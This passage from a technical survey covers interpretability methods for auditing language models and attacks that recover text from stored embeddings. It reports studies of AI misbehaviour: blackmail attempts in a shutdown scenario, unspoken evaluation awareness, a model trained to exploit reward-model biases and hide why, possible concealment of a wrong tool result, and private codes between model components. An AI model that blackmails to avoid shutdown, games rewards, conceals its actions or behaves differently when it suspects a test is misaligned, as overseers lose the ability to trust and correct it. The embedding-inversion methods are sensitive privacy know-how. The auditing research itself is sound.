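The largest gaps are in SAEGuardBench, which tests jailbreak detection with six datasets and four open models. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) compares probes on raw activations with probes on autoencoder features.

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, autoencoder features |
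|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder features did no better than guessing. The gap remained when Rahman used other layers, wider dictionaries and nonlinear classifiers. Rahman attributes it to the reconstruction loss, which favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Activations can vary little along the direction that separates a jailbreak from a harmless prompt, so leaving that direction out hardly increases the loss. Two findings fit this explanation. One component of the safety-related subspace carried 13% of the variance in the reconstructions and 58% in the reconstruction error, and adding the raw activations back recovered 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance.

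The raw probe's perfect score on Llama 3.3 70B may mean that the datasets are easy to separate by topic or format, and some of what the autoencoders lost may have been these shortcuts. The results also don't apply to every dictionary, since OpenAI's was useful on most tasks. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on chat and took each feature's highest strength across all tokens, which Tillman and Mossing found crucial. But an auditor who has labelled examples and no dictionary has little reason to train one.

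### Using dictionaries for discovery

Defenders of autoencoders reply that discovering unknown features is a different task from detecting known ones. All the comparisons above start from labelled examples, and an auditor who has those already knows what to look for. Barez and colleagues take this view, saying that autoencoders were designed to find out which features exist. They recommend probes and other supervised methods once the auditor has a concept in mind.

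The reply is valid but limited, and Rahman's result still holds. If a dictionary has dropped the direction that distinguishes jailbreaks, browsing its features won't reveal that direction. The detection tests use known concepts to estimate how much a search for unknown ones might miss.

Rahman proposes using a probe on raw activations to flag prompts, then using the autoencoder to list each flagged prompt's strongest features and help explain why it was flagged. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on datasets held out from training. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the top ten features had a safety-related label, but this is useful only if such labels appear much less often for harmless prompts.

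In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to map rare safety concepts systematically in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained autoencoders on conversations about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To find the relevant features, they prepared 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contained a concept, such as human trafficking, and the other was a language model's rewrite that removed the concept and changed as little else as possible. They kept features that were active on many of the originals and few of the rewrites. A reasoning model then labeled each feature.

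Testing the labels is the most expensive step. The reasoning model predicted only whether a feature would be active in each segment of a text, rather than its strength at every token, which cut the cost by 55%. The resulting public catalogue contains 1,758 features, including 309 related to pornography, with separate ones for website addresses, platform names and slang.

Weng and colleagues also compared dictionaries that allowed different numbers of active features. The figures for this comparison are from layer 17, where each dictionary had 20,480 features.

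| Where they read the activations | Active features per token | Increase in the model's prediction loss | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.124 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.069 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.048 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.020 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 1.095 | 505 |

The dictionary with the best reconstruction contained no safety features that passed the filter, so an auditor who chose it for its low loss would have found none. In the residual stream, the loss rose by more than 1, which in the usual units (nats) means perplexity roughly tripled. That reconstruction was therefore missing much of the information the model uses.

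The labels are rough. With the best of three labelling models, DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.33, so a typical label explains only about a tenth of the variation. The search is also not fully open, because Weng and colleagues chose four domains, trained on text from them and selected features using pairs built around known concepts. Their method can reveal unlisted distinctions within a domain, but it would probably miss a danger outside all four.

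### Reading neurons directly

Auditors need a dictionary only if a model's own neurons are hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most are not hard to read. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped write *Zoom In*. Its example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars persuaded many people that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

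The essay attributes the unreadable neurons in that image classifier, InceptionV1, to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but these neurons did not merge unrelated things.

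Two 2023 studies of language models had discouraging results. In Anthropic's single-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B are much more encouraging. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", since these push the residual stream in opposite directions. An estimated 90% or so of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

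On this account, many apparent mixtures grow from a single feature during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who examined the neuron only after training would see it respond to seemingly unrelated strings.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), also from Goodfire, provides more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of what matters for prediction is in the strong activations. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

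Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. The output can show what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both on text about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and on text about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

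If this holds up, it helps auditors considerably, because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and two auditors with the same model will be looking at the same neurons. Labelling all of them is also practical. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 of them, written by a model of only 8 billion parameters. The John neuron shows a weakness of such catalogues, because its automatic description covers when it is active but does not mention "John".

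The first objection, which Cammarata concedes, is that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Even on the published estimate, 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, and an unusual capability could depend on those.

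The 95% accuracy also comes from an easy test, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron was strongly active in 1% of passages, and the description had the same error rate for active and inactive passages. Only about 16% of the description's predictions of activity would be correct. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Other researchers still find neurons that respond to several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that this is true even of neurons strongly associated with one concept, although each concept tends to activate a neuron within its own range of strengths. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components did.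 Cammarata could also attribute that result to the model's architecture.

A neuron with a single output may also be a poor detector. The John neuron does one thing, but an auditor cannot tell from its activity whether the subject is password cracking or scripture. This may help explain why, in Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. For known concepts, then, neurons are much like autoencoder features in that they are useful when an auditor has no labels, but a probe usually works better when labels are available.

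According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the internals of leading models. That could be true even if every neuron had a clear label, because a label does not explain how neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

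Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), build features out of groups of neurons, partly because autoencoder features often fail causal tests. Groups suit concepts that no single neuron covers, but the auditor must again choose a method for finding them, and the results will omit any concept that the method fails to group.

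## Putting a model's internal states into words

Someone still has to work out what each feature or neuron means. Several methods skip that step and turn an activation directly into words. Their output ranges from a ranked list of single tokens to a few paragraphs. Longer outputs can express more, but they also contain more made-up details.

### Reading an activation as the next word

The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. It takes the matrix W that a model uses after its last layer to score the vocabulary, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer:

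logit lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before output and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The reading consists of the highest-ranked tokens. It needs no training and only one matrix multiplication.

The logit lens relies on directions having the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end, which is roughly true in late layers but not in early ones. The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a linear map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. As a result, the map learns to predict the model's answer instead of showing the steps towards it.

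*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own method, the Jacobian lens. One test question required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars as an intermediate step to answer "red". The table gives depth as a percentage of the model's layers.

| Lens | Top reading at successive depths |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58%, then "Mars", then "red" |
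| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onwards |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of an offset that is the same for every input. An auditor looking for intermediate steps is better off with the untrained logit lens.

### The Jacobian lens and the "global workspace"

The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to an activation would change what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For layer L, it uses the matrix

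J(L) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(L, t),

taken over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts. Each entry of the matrix gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit change in one coordinate of the earlier vector. The reading is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J(L)·h)).

Setting J(L) to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. The derivative on a single prompt mostly reflects how the model is using a concept at that moment. Averaging the derivative over many prompts leaves what the activation generally makes the model likely to say. Averaging over ten prompts was enough for this method to outperform the other two lenses at finding known intermediate steps.

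The lens also assigns each token a direction in activation space, so researchers can swap one concept for another. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the "spider" swap had worked only because that direction contained some of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

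Gurnee and colleagues relate these results to global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they share. In the middle layers of Claude, about 25 token directions were active at a time, accounting for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, yet they seemed to carry much of the model's unspoken reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe for the intermediate concept and split it into the part that lens directions could express, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens directions fixed.

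Other processing bypasses these directions. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might likewise fail to show a harmful behaviour that a model has practised often enough.

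The comparison with consciousness is less firm than these experimental results. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, and a single pass through a transformer has no direct counterpart to the recurrent loops that carry information around the brain. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. An outside replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced the core claims.

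The most useful result for auditors comes from a simulated company in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to tests and fiction. The model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Recognising the test had therefore prevented some of the bad behaviour, although the model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

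The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, comes out as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. And an auditor has to notice the important words. In a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 tokens even on ordinary requests, while the logit lens gave neither. But the researchers knew the hidden objective and counted those two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them among unremarkable words such as "chat" and "assistant".

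### Asking questions about an activation

An auditor can get whole-sentence descriptions of an activation by inserting it into a language model's prompt in place of a word's vector and asking the model about it. Models can answer such questions to some extent without training, but they do much better with it. *LatentQA* introduced a method for training a decoder model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Its training data come from conversations in which an instruction fixes some property in advance. For instance, a user tells the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The decoder receives an activation from later in the conversation and a question about how the assistant will engage the user, and it learns to answer that the assistant will present paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

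Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better after first learning a more general task, such as reproducing the text just before an activation. An auditor can ask an oracle whether the audited model recognises that it is being evaluated. But researchers can train oracles only on properties they can establish independently, so an answer about a hidden aim depends on the oracle generalising from easier cases.

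The question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles on the *LatentQA* data and found that simply rewording the question changed scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained with a basic recipe on a single narrow dataset, so better ones may be more reliable. An auditor should still word the question in several ways and also ask it about activations for which the answer should be no.

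### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in text without needing questions or labelled activations. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but with text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, build it from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation inside a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the original activation came from, and a linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the estimate.

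If V(h) is the description of activation h, and R(V(h)) is the vector rebuilt from it, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

with every h scaled to length one. The researchers report the share of variance explained,

1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

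A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training began with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries listing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser then learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

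Next, the researchers trained both parts together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate words, and the error cannot pass back through them. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. After this stage, the autoencoders explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, raising this figure from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

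The loss doesn't measure truth, so a false description is as good as a true one if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The descriptions may also reproduce patterns from Opus 4.5's summaries, which were guesses at what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They therefore used five tasks with known answers to check whether descriptions became more informative during training. Performance rose for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%.

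### Two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

Pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, unable to sleep, and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian even at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a different reply language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

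The model seemed fixated on guessing the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples. This is good support for the hypothesis, but only retraining without those examples would show that they caused the behaviour.

It does not prove that each description was accurate. Gurnee and colleagues had an auditing agent examine the same transcript with the Jacobian lens, and it found no specifically Russian words before "vodka". The lens may have missed the information, or the verbaliser, itself a copy of a Claude model, may have inferred "Russian" from weaker hints in the activation.

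In the other investigation, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. An auditor might suspect concealment, especially because the system prompt told the model that the user could not see tool results and that it should report them accurately.

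According to the descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool, and reused that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They checked whether the model had reused its earlier result by tracing how sparse features influenced the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active when the model read the question, influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active at the tool's output.

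The conclusion about intent is less well supported, because the feature analysis doesn't test it. In what appears to be the same test, the Jacobian lens gave "hiding" before the tool had returned anything and "secret" immediately after it returned the wrong result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the wording of the system prompt. An auditor could easily mistake such a representation of the instructions for a motive.

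### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail the engineer who planned to shut it down, without writing that the situation might be a test. But descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No one can check these descriptions against what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower a model's suspicion and checked whether their measure changed as expected.

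For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activations at those tokens. A grading model flagged a transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grading model agreed with them 97% of the time.

| What they changed | Expected effect on the measure | Result |
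|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real traffic | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 2 of 50 real coding transcripts flagged (4%) |
| Added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" | Higher or lower | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrote test prompts to resemble real requests | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, several differences within noise |

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the measure flagged 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai. The rate was above 5% on 10 tests, and on 7 of those the model never said that it suspected a test.

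Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the subject matter caused these alarms. With only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% on a test is therefore weak evidence, while 26% is hard to explain as noise. The any-of-50 rule also inflates small error rates. If errors were independent, one wrong flag per 1,000 descriptions would cause about 5% of transcripts to be flagged.

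The realism test changed ordinary prompts, for example by turning a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound into a message from someone who had just made one in the lab. In the steering test, the researchers added a vector to the activations. If the descriptions came from activations that still contained this vector, the result shows only that the verbaliser can read a direction that researchers have added.

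The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so the 50 randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the passage with the suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention it. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions.

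The Jacobian lens gives partial support. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. The score distinguished positions flagged by the autoencoder method from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. It also fell on all 11 tests when the prompts were more realistic, significantly so on 8. However, the AUROC only measures agreement between two imperfect methods, and both could be responding to the topic of testing rather than to suspicion of being tested.

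### Invented details and hidden codes

Verbalisers often invent things. One description of the rabbit couplet discussed below contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names, quotations or other specifics. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

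The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. The loss probably does little to correct false claims, since even the wrong chronicle's name helps the reconstructor infer that the text is about Korean history. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

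Repetition was a more practical guide. In descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text, the researchers found that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. This repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share information and the same verbaliser describes them all. The study also checked only claims about the text. Claims about what the model intends or suspects cannot be checked against the transcript, and they may be wrong more or less often.

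The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader cannot see. Some early runs without the supervised start did degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction should have become much worse if it depended on exact wording or order, but it got only slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow during training.

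Removing contradictory claims or cutting a description to two or three sentences made reconstruction much worse. The researchers expected this, because both changes remove content. Paraphrase and translation would not expose a code carried by the choice of details. For example, if the verbaliser regularly named a certain wrong king to signal something else about the activation, a French translation would still name that king. The drop in quality after removing contradictions is consistent with some false details carrying information in this way.

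### Editing a description to change behaviour

The reconstructor also allows an auditor to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They rewrote the description so that every reference to the rabbit rhyme fitted a mouse, and turned both versions back into activations. The difference between the two,

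Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description),

is a steering vector, which they added to the activation h at the line break:

h → h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖.

With a steering strength α of at least 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

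Since the edited text contained "mouse", the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the formula and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit did not mention the answer it was meant to produce, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

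### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help with a complete investigation. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model's training texts included an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

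An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model and examined it with various tools. It succeeded if it found the common cause of these habits, which was that the model recognised them as known biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that attributed this to these biases.

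The natural language autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help those that could search only the pretraining texts, because they soon found the invented study by searching for "reward model". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits but none for the motive behind them. Agents with natural language autoencoders didn't find significantly more of the habits, but they were better at connecting a habit to its cause.

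Several choices made success easier than it would be in a real audit. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from an autoencoder trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the concept that connected them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the previous rules had undervalued. The agents still failed in at least 85% of runs.

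The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the invented study. It may have linked chocolate in a recipe to one of the biases even if the activation did not encode that link. This doesn't matter for finding the motive, because the information still came from the model under audit. But it means success in the game is not evidence that the descriptions faithfully report the activations.

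### Using descriptions as leads

An auditor should use these descriptions to form hypotheses and confirm them by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did by changing "vodka" to "champagne" and by searching the training data. The auditor can look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, discard claims that the transcript contradicts, and work out what else would be true if the remaining hypothesis were right. The next step is to change the prompt, train a probe with proper controls, or ablate the suspected feature. Asking a second verbaliser trained in the same way is a weak check, because it may share the first one's tendencies.

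The computation required also limits how much text an auditor can describe. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript requires generating 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer at each position, so an auditor can run it at every position and generate the longer descriptions only where something looks unusual. Gurnee and colleagues compared auditing agents equipped with each method on 18 claims about six transcripts. The agents did about equally well on four transcripts, but those using the lens did much worse on the other two, the Russian reply and the rewarded even numbers. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the correct answers came from the autoencoder study.

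As with probes, finding nothing is weak evidence that the information is absent, since the auditor may have picked the wrong layer or tokens. The information may also take a form that a model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model cannot name, although methods that analyse activations directly can detect it.

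## Auditing stored embeddings for private text, bias and hazardous biology

Companies keep embeddings in search indexes, often with one vector per passage, and many send the vectors to a supplier that runs the search. The supplier returns the position of the best match and never handles the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that sending only vectors automatically protects privacy, because a vector supposedly keeps a text's meaning but loses its wording.

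An auditor of stored embeddings has to find out what someone who holds the vectors could learn from them. That amount can increase over time, because someone with a stolen copy of an index can try attacks that researchers invent later.

### Recovering text from its embedding

Early work recovered only an unordered collection of words from an embedding, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered whole sentences. One model guesses the text from its embedding, and a second model repeatedly corrects the guess using the difference between the guess's embedding and the original text's embedding. For a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and date of birth, and the fourth version matched the original exactly.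 The attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights.

This method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. The result depended heavily on the attacker's effort. The first guess was never exactly right, and 50 rounds of correcting a single candidate recovered 41%. Reaching 92% required comparing several candidates in each round.

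Longer texts are harder to recover exactly from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 61% for web passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens, although the longer reconstructions still had most of the right words.

Exact recovery also understates the harm. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, Morris and colleagues recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names. (The names were invented replacements for ones that the hospital data had left out.)

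Elaasar and Lopes tested the same kind of attack on two newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. For each category, the table shows the share of 800 texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
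| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These figures depend on the strength of the attack, so they don't rank the three models by privacy. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once and allowed five rounds of correction with a single candidate. Their 9.0% for Wikipedia passages in GTR-base is about a tenth of what Morris and colleagues achieved on the same embedding model with more search and an attack trained on Wikipedia. An auditor who ran only the weaker attack would have badly underestimated the risk.

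The health-related texts were instructions about health topics rather than patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack on mismatched embeddings. Doing so would have shown how much of a reconstruction comes from the attacking model's knowledge of common phrases. That knowledge could hardly produce exact matches at these rates, but it may well raise scores on looser measures of similarity.

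### Translating between embedding spaces

Both attacks assume that the attacker can query the model that produced the embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from an unknown model's space into a known model's space. A company may therefore get less protection from concealing which model produced its index.

Jha and colleagues trained a translator on two sets of embeddings, one from each model, computed from different texts, so no vector in one set had a counterpart in the other. The translator learns to produce vectors that resemble the target model's own, preserve the distances between texts, and can be translated back to the originals. This can work only if the two models arrange texts in similar ways. The researchers conjecture that models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a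 common structure.

To test a translation, the researchers checked whether it lay closer to the correct target vector than to any of 8,191 others. Between models built on different base networks, 82% to 100% of translations passed this test for texts resembling the training data. (Vectors from models with the same base network usually matched without any translation.) For medical records, which are very different from the training data, 1% to 60% passed.

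They then turned translated vectors back into text with a method from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which doesn't need separate training for each embedding model. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed some information about the original email. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 89% because the sample was only 50 emails, and that doesn't allow for the choice of the best pair. "Some information" is also a low bar. One reconstruction of an email to John about trades mentioned future transactions and "John G".

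Diagnoses were harder to extract. Jha and colleagues chose ten guesses per medical record from 2,673 disease descriptions. For models with different base networks, at least one guess was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when the researchers had access to the right model.

The attack also works better when the stolen index is large. In one pair of models, a translator found the right match 92% of the time when trained on a million vectors from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Concealing the model may therefore slow down an attack on a small, specialised index, but it's poor protection for a large one of ordinary text.

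### What to measure before calling an index safe

The auditor should attack embeddings of the organisation's own kind of text, at the passage length it stores. It helps to plant records with known names, account numbers and diagnoses and report the recovery rate for each, since an attack can garble a sentence and still recover the name. Running the same attack on shuffled embeddings gives the recovery rate expected from guessing alone.

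The report should also state how much effort went into the attack and whether recovery was still rising when the attack stopped. If an attack recovers none of 1,000 planted names, the true recovery rate under those conditions could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 names in an index of a million.

Even if nobody can reconstruct text from a vector, anyone who can query the embedding model can embed a guess and see whether it matches a stored vector. This can expose short records with few possible values, such as a name followed by a diagnosis.

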